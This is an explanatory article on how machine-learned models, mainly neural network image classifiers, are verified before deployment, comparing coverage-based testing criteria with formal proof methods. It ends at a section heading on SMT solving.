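# Verifying Machine-Learned Models: Which Methods Supply Which Assurance Evidence

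## What model verification must show, and the three qualities asked of its evidence

Model verification is the stage between training and deployment at which engineers gather evidence that a machine-learned model will meet its requirements on inputs that were absent from its training data. It matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, sometimes irreversibly, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021; first circulated in 2019) surveys the methods that supply this evidence. It sets out three qualities that the evidence should have and matches 19 methods to them.

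### What a trained model is, and where verification fits

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. For example, a classifier might receive a camera image and return the name of the road sign in it. If the classifier is a neural network, the kind of model that most verification research addresses, the image enters as a list of pixel values and passes through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for many example images and adjusts the weights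 step by step to reduce a measure of the error.

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a model into four stages. In data management, engineers collect, clean and label examples, and add artificial ones where real data would be too expensive or dangerous to obtain. They then have separate data sets for training and verification. In model learning, they choose a type of model, define the error that training should reduce, and train the model. Model verification is the third stage. In deployment, engineers connect the verified model to sensors and the rest of the system, monitor it in operation, and update it when needed. Developers may repeat these stages several times, because they have to collect more data or retrain the model if it fails verification.

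Verification starts from a trained model, a data set not used in training, and a list of requirements. The requirements come from the larger system. If a manufacturer plans to sell a self-driving car in the United Kingdom, for example, the sign classifier has to recognise British road signs. Verification produces a verified model and a verification result. Ashmore and colleagues say the result should be open to audit and contain enough information for a potential user to judge whether the model suits a particular application. A pass mark alone would not be enough, because someone who wants to reuse the British classifier in Portugal needs to see from the result that the evidence covers only British signs.

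The word "validation" regularly causes confusion because machine-learning developers use it for the repeated checks they run during training to tune the training algorithm, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Verification here means testing the model against stated requirements, and it begins only after training has ended, so it differs from both.

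### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

Engineers who write conventional safety-critical software break down requirements for the system into finer ones, then write code to meet each of them. An auditor can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to its code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the aviation industry's standards depend on this traceability, and that learned models break it. A learned model's intended behaviour emerges from its training data, and its weights have no meaning that a person can read, so an auditor cannot trace a requirement to a weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which were then drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, likewise explains that people design ordinary software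 for other people to read, whereas a machine produces a learned model's low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, that formal methods have traditionally assumed that engineers can determine what a system does by how they design it and can infer what it does from its source code. Neither assumption holds for a learned model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Two networks with identical code but different weights can behave entirely differently.

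Testers of conventional software also rely on structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program their tests have run. Branch coverage, for example, is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points that at least one test has triggered. Low coverage is a useful warning because code that has never run may contain a fault. Branch coverage doesn't provide this warning for a neural network. The code for a ReLU neuron contains a single decision, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The computer runs that code for thousands of neurons on every image, and some of the sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one photograph of a road sign is enough for full branch coverage of the neuron code. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing about avionics, likewise state that a single test case can give 100% structural coverage of a network. Ashmore and colleagues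 conclude that high branch coverage of this code is evidence of almost nothing about what the network has learned.

Conventional checks are still useful for the software around the model. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace, a commercial bug-finding tool, on the source code of YOLO, a widely used network for recognising objects in images. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. Such faults are worth finding because they could spoil a well-trained model. But the analysis covered only the code, so it could not have shown whether YOLO recognises, for example, a pedestrian at dusk.

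Regulators have also found ways to fit some machine-learned models into their existing procedures. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how the company and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The two parties deliberately chose a low-criticality function, with a pilot always there to judge the advice, so the precedent does not cover functions whose failure would endanger an aircraft. The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 was similarly cautious. Its first issue was to exclude models that keep learning in service and the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels.

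### The three activities

Ashmore and colleagues split verification into three activities. In the first, called requirement encoding, engineers turn each requirement into tests, mathematical properties, or both. Suppose the car must recognise stop signs in poor weather. A team might encode this requirement as a test set of stop signs photographed in rain and fog, with a minimum rate of correct answers. It might also write a property, which is a precise statement about the model's outputs over a defined set of inputs. For instance, the classifier must return "stop" for every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by no more than a set amount per pixel.

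The test and the property are not equivalent to each other or to the original requirement. The test represents "poor weather" as a particular collection of photographs, while the property represents it as a numerical distance. To choose well, a team needs to know enough about driving to spell out what the requirement leaves implicit, and it needs to know the weaknesses of the technology. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the examples of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to cause an error.

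In test-based verification, engineers feed inputs to the model and compare its outputs with the results they expect. Much of this testing independently rechecks qualities that the developers measured during training, such as accuracy and robustness. The test data may resemble the training data, but engineers can also add cases to probe a particular weakness. They should also check whether the tests exercise the model and cover its range of inputs well enough, and they should be able to repeat the tests to compare versions of the model.

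Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. If the property fails, the method typically produces a counterexample, an input that violates it. Ashmore and colleagues call the evidence from formal verification "irrefutable", which is fair as a description of the proof that the property holds, but whether the property captures the requirement depends on how well someone encoded it.

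### The three qualities

The survey uses the word "desiderata" for the qualities that make verification evidence compelling. It draws them from the research it reviews and proposes three for this stage.

Evidence is *comprehensive* if it covers all the requirements and operating conditions of the model's intended use, and the qualities that engineers should have secured at earlier stages, such as the completeness of the training data and the robustness of the model. For example, the evidence for a car's sign classifier is not comprehensive if the car will drive at night but its makers tested the classifier only on daytime images.

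Evidence is *contextually relevant* if the tests and properties correspond to conditions that are meaningful for the system that will use the model. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car, where robustness to changes in image contrast means less than robustness to changes in the weather. Researchers presumably choose contrast so often because it is easy to vary and to express in a formula, but a safety engineer needs to know how the model performs in conditions such as fog.

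Evidence is *comprehensible* if the people who have to act on it, including developers, system engineers and regulators, can understand it. Its limits and assumptions should be clear, and a failure report should contain enough detail for someone to fix the cause. For example, if developers learn that a car's vision model misses white cars driving away on forest roads, they know which pictures to collect next. They would not learn this from an array of pixel values on which the model gave the wrong answer.

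Aviation regulators now ask for much the same comprehensiveness, context and comprehensibility, though not in the survey's terms. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how it connects to the safety assessment, and what the boundaries are of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The agency also wants users and authorities to have the information they need to understand a system's limitations and assumptions.

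None of the three qualities has a pass mark. Ashmore and colleagues say that their relative importance depends on the setting, and engineers may have to trade one against another. This is sensible, but whoever signs off the model then has a hard judgement to make.

### How the methods match the qualities

The survey rates each of its 19 methods as fully supporting, partly supporting or not supporting each quality. The table below groups 18 of them into families and omits the independent derivation of test cases, which is a rule about who should write the tests rather than a testing or proof technique.

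| Family of methods | Number | Comprehensive | Contextually relevant | Comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and robustness tests, coverage measures, automatic generation of test inputs | 5 | Full | Partial for the two coverage measures | None |
| Proofs about neural networks, random forests (collections of decision trees) and machine-learning libraries | 4 | Full | None | None |
| Tests from simulation, realistic synthetic data or system-level requirements | 4 | Full | Full for three, partial for simulation | Partial for three |
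| Tables of failures that guide the collection of new training data | 1 | Full | Partial | Full |
| Probabilistic verification of systems that learn by reward | 1 | Full | None | None |
| Checks for unwanted bias | 1 | None | Full | None |
| Confidence levels; evaluation of how well people can interpret the model | 2 | None | Full for interpretability, partial for confidence levels | Full |

Fifteen of these 18 methods fully support comprehensiveness, five fully support contextual relevance, and only three fully support comprehensibility. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the methods concern comprehensiveness and that the other two qualities are poorly supported. They add that test-based methods outnumber formal ones and work on any type of model. The few formal methods apply largely to neural networks, and because they are abstract, they help little with contextual relevance or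 comprehensibility.

The survey's marks are judgements about what each method is for, and a full mark does not mean that the method works well. For example, coverage measures have full marks for comprehensiveness, yet the survey acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated the practical benefit of reaching any particular level of coverage, and that engineers therefore cannot set a threshold. The number of methods also does not measure the strength of the evidence, because one good method might be worth more than five weak ones. It does show fairly clearly where researchers had put their effort by the time of the survey.

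The authors also listed eight open challenges for this stage, with the labels MV01 to MV08:

- MV01: find out which errors are typical of learned models, and how to detect and protect against them.
- MV02: develop measures of test coverage that have both theoretical and empirical support.
- MV03: extend formal verification to models other than neural networks.
- MV04: map requirements to the features of the input that a model works with.
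- MV05: build a general framework for generating synthetic tests, since the existing tools serve particular applications such as driving.
- MV06: connect the internal states of systems that learn by reward, without an expert's model of their environment, to real-world situations.
- MV07: use the counterexamples from formal methods, which show similar inputs with unexpectedly different outputs, to improve models.
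- MV08: find general ways for performance failures to inform the next round of training.

Challenges MV01 to MV03 concern comprehensiveness, MV04 to MV06 concern contextual relevance, and MV07 and MV08 concern comprehensibility. The challenges are spread almost evenly across the three qualities, but the methods are not. Even the quality that the methods served best still had basic unsolved problems.

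### Five views of which evidence to trust

No method in the survey fully supports all three qualities, and people who must accept or reject a model disagree about what to rely on. Advocates of coverage-based testing want to measure how much of a model or its input range the tests have exercised, and to look for faults in the rest. Those who favour mathematical proof argue that a finite set of tests can always miss a failure, so they want a guarantee for every input in a stated region. Reliability engineers prefer to estimate how often the model will fail on the mix of inputs it will receive in use. Other researchers care most about realism, and consider a test or proof worth little unless it represents conditions the system will meet, such as fog or a dirty lens. Supporters of safety cases, including the developers of the University of York's AMLAS method, argue that engineers should combine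 several kinds of evidence in one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

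## The case for testing with coverage measures

Engineers can run any kind of model on inputs they choose, and every failure they find is a concrete example that a developer can examine. Finding failures also takes little computing power. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 neural networks that recognised images, predicted steering angles or detected malware. The program ran on a laptop and took about a second on average to produce an input that exposed an error. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend in the road but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same picture.

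However, testing has no natural end, so a team needs a rule for when it has done enough. Conventional software has such rules. For example, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires tests to run every statement in the program at least once (100% statement coverage) at two levels of criticality. Advocates of coverage-based testing want a comparable rule for learned models. They reason that similar tests tend to reveal the same fault repeatedly, so a test set of a given size should find more faults if its tests make the model behave in different ways.

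A coverage criterion needs certain mathematical properties to work as a stopping rule. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that its value should never fall when testers add a test, not depend on the order of the tests, and have a known maximum. They criticise a newer criterion, NLC, on all three counts. A criterion that counts how many items on a fixed list the tests have reached has these properties automatically, and most of the criteria below work this way.

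### Normal tests and robustness tests

Ashmore and colleagues borrow a distinction from safety-critical software between normal tests, which check typical behaviour, and robustness tests, which try to provoke undesirable behaviour. The two kinds of test use different inputs. A model's input domain is everything it will accept, so if it takes grey images of 256 by 256 pixels, the domain includes random speckle of that size. The operational domain is the much smaller set of inputs that the model may receive in its intended use. The failure domain contains inputs that arrive when another part of the system has broken, and the adversarial domain contains inputs from an attacker. A picture taken through a lens with a fly on it belongs to the operational domain, but one taken through a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain.

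Normal tests come mainly from the operational domain, with some from the other two domains. Robustness tests may come from anywhere in the input domain, so they don't have to look realistic. A team must therefore show that a simulator producing normal tests resembles the real world, but only that a generator of robustness tests works as intended.

Robustness testers of ordinary software also know which faults to look for, because decades of experience have taught them the typical errors, such as numbers too large for their allotted memory. Fewer typical errors are known for learned models. When testers don't know what kind of fault to look for, it makes sense to spread the tests widely, and they can use a coverage measure to check whether they have done so.

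### Coverage of the data

Data coverage is the share of relevant inputs or conditions that the tests represent. Engineers can measure it for any type of model because it requires no access to the model's internals. Ashmore and colleagues recommend starting with simple plots of how often each feature takes each value, which they say can be surprisingly informative. For a road-sign classifier, such a plot might show that hardly any test photographs were taken in winter. Engineers can also search for large regions of the input domain that contain no examples.

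Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. Suppose a team lists four conditions with three values each: weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), road (motorway, city street, country lane) and the state of the sign (clean, dirty, partly hidden). There are 81 combinations, and each further condition with three values triples the number. Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it only has to cover every combination of a few conditions at a time. The four conditions form six pairs with nine combinations each, and nine well-chosen tests cover all 54. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) justifies the method by observing that most faults in conventional software involve only a few interacting parameters. The nine tests will include fog at night, but they may miss a failure that occurs only in fog, at night, on a country lane.

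Somebody also has to write the list of conditions, and it may leave out something that matters to the model. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes two criteria that derive the list from data. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each image into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The tester divides the range of each number into sections and records which combinations of sections the tests reach. One criterion, Input Distribution Coverage, also filters out test images that are too unlike the training data. The tester no longer has to guess the conditions, but the numbers have no agreed meaning, so it may be hard to tell that an uncovered combination stands for, say, wet signs at dusk.

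### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Photographs that differ in every listed condition may still activate much the same neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed measuring coverage inside the network. Their criterion, neuron coverage, is an analogue of statement coverage. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

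where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on test x, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but its text and experiments use the definition given here.)

Consider a layer of four neurons, a threshold of 0.5 and two tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

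In a network of four neurons with an activation threshold of 0.5, test A activates neurons 1 and 3, and test B activates neurons 3 and 4. Together, the tests activate three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 75%. To reach 100%, the tester needs an input that pushes neuron 2 above the threshold.

Pei and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that this number is informative. First, ten randomly chosen inputs were enough for full code coverage of all 15 networks, but they never activated more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, and they activated at most 1.5% in the three networks for general photographs. Second, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network of 268 neurons, where a single image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46, so the set of active neurons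 gives some information about the kind of input the network has received.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on each of three digit-recognition networks in less than eight seconds, starting from nine images. This measurement excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. A tester who stopped there would have seen very little of what the networks can do.

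In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with finer divisions. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They then divide this range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose that each neuron's output in the example ranged from 0 to 1 during training, and that k is 4. The two tests reach two sections each for neurons 1, 3 and 4, but only one for neuron 2, because both of its outputs are 0.1. They therefore cover 7 of 16 sections, or 44%. The criterion would still require, among other things, a test on which neuron 3's output is below 0.25. Neuron coverage would not require that test, because neuron 3 has already passed the threshold.

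Boundary coverage concerns outputs outside the range seen in training. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest:

boundary coverage = (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / (2 × |N|)

Neither test in the example leaves the range from 0 to 1, so boundary coverage is 0 of 8. If the neurons are ReLUs, no test could bring it to 100%, because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, avoids this problem by counting only the upper regions.

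The DeepGauge experiments suggest how demanding these criteria are. On LeNet-4, a digit network with 148 neurons, the standard test set of 10,000 images reached 39.7% of the sections when k was 10,000, and 9.1% of the boundary regions. Adding 10,000 adversarial images of one type raised the figures to 52.3% and 16.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of finding defects. However, the combined set was twice as large, which weakens the comparison, because any extra images would probably have produced some of the rise. An image can reach only one section per neuron, so 10,000 images could cover all 10,000 of a neuron's sections only if each fell into a different one.

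### Combinations of neurons

The criteria so far treat each neuron separately, although a fault may arise only when certain neurons are active together. DeepCT, the tool that Ma and colleagues built, applies combinatorial testing to the neurons of a layer. It treats each neuron as on or off and considers all groups of t neurons. A group of two has four on/off patterns, and a group of t has 2^t. The authors define two measures:

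sparse coverage = (groups for which the tests reach every pattern) / (number of groups)

dense coverage = (patterns reached, summed over all groups) / (2^t × number of groups)

DeepCT counts a neuron as on if its output is above zero, but this example keeps the earlier threshold of 0.5 because it is easier to follow. Test A then gives the pattern on, off, on, off, and test B gives off, off, on, on. The four neurons form six pairs, each with four possible patterns, for a total of 24. The tests reach 11 of these, so dense coverage is 46%. Sparse coverage is zero because two tests can produce at most two of the four patterns for any pair. Full coverage would require more tests, including one that turns on both neurons 1 and 4.

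The number of patterns to cover rises quickly with the size of the layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and almost two million patterns, some of which may be impossible to produce with any input.

### The avionics criterion adapted to networks

Avionics guidance prescribes modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software at the highest level of criticality. This criterion requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program brakes if the car is moving and either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle. With the car moving, a tester tries the radar alone (the program brakes), neither sensor (it does not) and the camera alone (it brakes). A fourth test repeats the camera's report with the car stationary, and the program does not brake. Each of the three conditions has now changed the outcome while the other two stayed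 the same.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this to neural networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. The basic version, sign-sign coverage, checks whether the sum entering each neuron is negative. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if, from one test to the other, the sums entering the condition neuron and the decision neuron both change sign and no other sum in the condition neuron's layer does. Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the full set of tests covers. Three other versions replace one or both of the sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

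The worked example in the paper that introduced sign-sign coverage raises a doubt about the criterion. Three neurons with outputs a, b and c feed a decision neuron that computes 2a − 7b + c. On one input the outputs are 0.4, 0 and 0, and the decision neuron's sum is 0.8. On another they are 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. Of the three neurons, only the first has a sum that changes sign (the definition counts zero as positive), so under the criterion it counts as the cause of the change in the decision. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2. In ordinary MC/DC the other conditions stay the same, because each can only be true or false. A neuron can keep its sign while its output changes by a large amount, so sign-sign coverage is weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC, on which it is modelled.

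Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of testing, because two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) reports that coverage increases very slowly with each new test, and describes a relaxed version that lets several condition neurons change at once. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) instead groups neurons into sets and applies the criterion to the sets. It also argues that criteria of this family are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because they resemble established measures for ordinary software. Regulators may well accept familiar criteria more readily, but familiarity is not evidence that a criterion finds faults.

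### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting neurons reveals little about the value of any single test. They measure how far the network's reaction to an input differs from its reactions to the training data. The list of neuron outputs that an input produces is its activation trace. In the likelihood-based version, the tester estimates from the training traces how densely they populate each part of the space of possible traces. If f(x) is the estimated density at the trace of input x, then

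surprise(x) = −log f(x)

so a rarer trace gives a higher value. The distance-based version is for classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class as x, and calls the distance to it dist_a. From that training trace it then measures the distance to the nearest trace of any other class, dist_b:

surprise(x) = dist_a / dist_b

For example, if a stop-sign photograph lies 3 units from the nearest stop-sign trace, and that trace lies 6 units from the nearest trace of another class, the surprise is 0.5.

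To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound, divides the range from zero to the bound into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a bound of 2 and ten buckets, the stop-sign photograph falls into the third bucket, and a thousand tests with the same surprise would give only 10% coverage. The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animals. Kim and colleagues found that retraining networks on adversarial images with a wide range of surprise could improve accuracy on such images by up to 77.5%. This is good evidence that surprise helps in choosing training examples, but it does not establish what bound a tester should set or how many buckets to fill.

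### How coverage-guided fuzzing generates tests

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a coverage measure decides which alterations are worth building on. Guo and colleagues divide the process into six steps, which for the road-sign classifier would go as follows:

1. The tester selects some existing photographs as starting points, called seeds. Most tools choose them at random, though some make sure that every class of sign is present.
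2. The fuzzer decides which seed to use next. A tool called DeepHunter, for instance, favours seeds that it has used less often.
3. It alters the seed, perhaps by brightening, rotating or blurring it, or by adding artificial fog. DeepHunter limits how many pixels may change and by how much, so that a stop sign still looks like one.
4. It runs the classifier on the new image and records both the answer and the neurons' outputs.
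5. It checks the answer, and saves the image as a failure if the answer is wrong.
6. It keeps the image as a new seed if the image has increased coverage, for example by pushing neuron 2 above 0.5 for the first time.

The fuzzer then returns to the second step and repeats the process until it reaches a coverage target or runs out of time. The last step makes the search cumulative. An image that activates a new neuron may not be a failure itself, but further changes to it may lead to one.

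Checking the answer requires a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The altered images have no labels, and paying people to label them would remove much of the cost advantage. Many tools assume that a mild alteration should leave the answer unchanged. This is called metamorphic testing. DeepXplore uses differential testing, which compares several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. This method misses errors that all the networks share.

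DeepXplore also replaces random alterations with a calculated direction. It starts from an image x that all the networks assign to the same class c, and picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image in small steps to increase

(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ1 × (network j's confidence in c) + λ2 × (output of neuron n)

The weights λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the aims. Since a network's output changes smoothly with its input almost everywhere, the program can calculate which change to each pixel would increase the total. It adjusts these changes to keep the image plausible, for instance by allowing only uniform changes in brightness or small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. It stops when the networks disagree. From 2,000 seeds per network, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements.

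Pei and colleagues tested the effect of the coverage term by running the program on digit images with and without it. In each of three trials, including the term led to fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one trial), but the images were further from their seeds. They regard this as a gain in diversity, since many of the disagreements found without the term may have the same cause. This is plausible, but a greater distance from the seed does not prove that the images expose different faults.

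Other tools calculate a test for each uncovered item directly. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) alternates between running the network on a real input and solving for a new input that would meet an unmet coverage requirement. DeepCT does something similar for its neuron patterns. Ma and colleagues first tried 10,000 random alterations of each of 1,000 digit images, which exposed errors near 266 of them in at least one of two networks. They then ran DeepCT on 50 of the images where random testing had found no errors, and it exposed errors near some of them. Because the images were selected from random testing's failures, the experiment does not show which method is better overall. It does suggest running random tests first, since they take less computation.

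### The present range of criteria

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. Of the coverage criteria they found, 73.4% use the neurons' outputs but not the weights, 13.9% need full access to the network, and 12.7% need only its inputs and outputs, which matters to buyers who can reach a model only through a supplier's server. Among criteria for standard networks, in which signals pass forward from layer to layer, about a third concern single neurons and slightly more concern paths through several layers. Newer criteria weight neurons by their importance to the decision, and some address other architectures, including the transformers behind language models.

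The experiments are much less varied than the criteria. Sixty-four of the 89 studies used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and 25 used ImageNet, a far more demanding collection of photographs. Sound, video and tabular data received little attention. Testing with coverage measures may apply to any model, but most of the experience with it comes from image classifiers.

Researchers also use coverage to save on labelling. A company with millions of unlabelled road photographs may have money to label only a few thousand, and it could choose the ones that add most to coverage. Guo and colleagues report that choosing by the model's uncertainty or by surprise often works better, because many coverage measures correlate only weakly with errors.

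## The case for mathematical proof

Coverage measures help testers spread out their tests, but a model may still fail on an input between two it handles correctly. A proof rules out such failures throughout the region it covers.

Testing can leave an enormous number of inputs untried. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took a picture of a handwritten 8 and checked whether a network would still recognise it however its 84 lightest pixels were brightened. Each pixel can take so many values in 64-bit arithmetic that there are more than 10^1154 possible brightened pictures, too many to test. The AI2 program proved in a single run that the network labels all of them as an 8.

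Proof methods can also find failures that strong tests miss. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares a verifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Both could change each pixel of a digit image by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD found errors for 39.22% of the test images, including those the network already got wrong. The verifier found errors for 48.98% and proved that no change within that limit could cause an error on the rest. A team that relied on PGD would have missed a fifth of the vulnerable images. The gap was much smaller (4.11% against 4.38%) for a network of the same design tested with changes of up to 0.1.

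### The verification problem

A verification problem has three parts: a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls the condition that defines X the pre-condition and the one that defines Y the post-condition. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X for which N(x) is outside Y, and prove the property by showing that none exists.

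A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property is true.

Local robustness is one such property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x' that satisfies

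|x'_i − x_i| ≤ δ for every component i

For the photograph of a stop sign, X contains every image within δ of the original at each pixel, and Y contains every output in which "stop" has the highest score. The verifier can check each other label separately. For "yield", it would prove that the score for "stop" minus the score for "yield" is positive throughout X. Much of verification therefore consists of finding a lower bound on a number that the network computes.

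The largest δ for which the property holds varies from input to input. Katz and colleagues checked five inputs of a network that advises aircraft. At one input, they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in about ten minutes that there was none for δ = 0.025. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only ones near the chosen input, so proofs around 10,000 test images guarantee nothing about an image far from all of them.

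The same form of statement can express different requirements. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that can prove that a credit decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute of the applicant changed. The tool can also treat the network's weights as uncertain, which is useful when engineers round them to save memory. In one experiment, where the uncertainty in one layer's weights matched the error from rounding them to 8 bits, NNV3 proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 digit images, while an earlier method did so for 13. The other 31 images may also be safe, but NNV3 could not prove it.

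### Why the exact problem is hard

Without its ReLUs, a network would only multiply its inputs by constants and add the results. Verification would then be a linear program, the problem of optimizing a linear expression under linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) therefore concludes that the nonlinear function determines how hard it is to answer questions about a network's inputs.

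Each ReLU is active if the sum entering it is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier only has to solve a linear program. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, which is about 10^90 for a network with 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues argued that this difficulty is fundamental because the problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

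The argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether someone can assign "true" or "false" to a list of variables so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one alternative is true, the three terms in the inner brackets add up to at least 1, the ReLU returns 0, and c is 1. Otherwise, c is 0. The network adds up the values of all m clauses, so its output can reach m only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below m would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

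The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. One way is to require that ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) equal 1/2, which holds only when x is 0 or 1. The original proof used a weaker condition that allowed intermediate values. It also did not show that a counterexample is short enough to check in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) corrects both flaws. In this version, the proposed solution is a list of ReLU states, and a linear program checks whether any input fits it. The paper also proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) and a single output.

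Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that none exists may require a verifier to rule out a huge number of cases.

A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each of them. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of regions grows at most like n^(hd). For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this bound is about 10^51. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

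In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) used mathematical proof to test whether hard networks are just rare cases whose weights happen to line up awkwardly. The analysis adds a little random noise to every weight. Under another standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network altered in this way. The theorems rule out a method that is always fast, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and other methods may still be fast on many networks people want to verify.

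### A small example

Consider a network with one input, one ReLU and the output

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x

The task is to prove that f(x) is at least −0.1 for every x from −1 to 1. This is true because f(x) is 2x − x = x when x is positive and −x otherwise, so the output is never below zero. A person can work this out immediately, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works with thousands of ReLUs.

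### SMT solving: Reluplex

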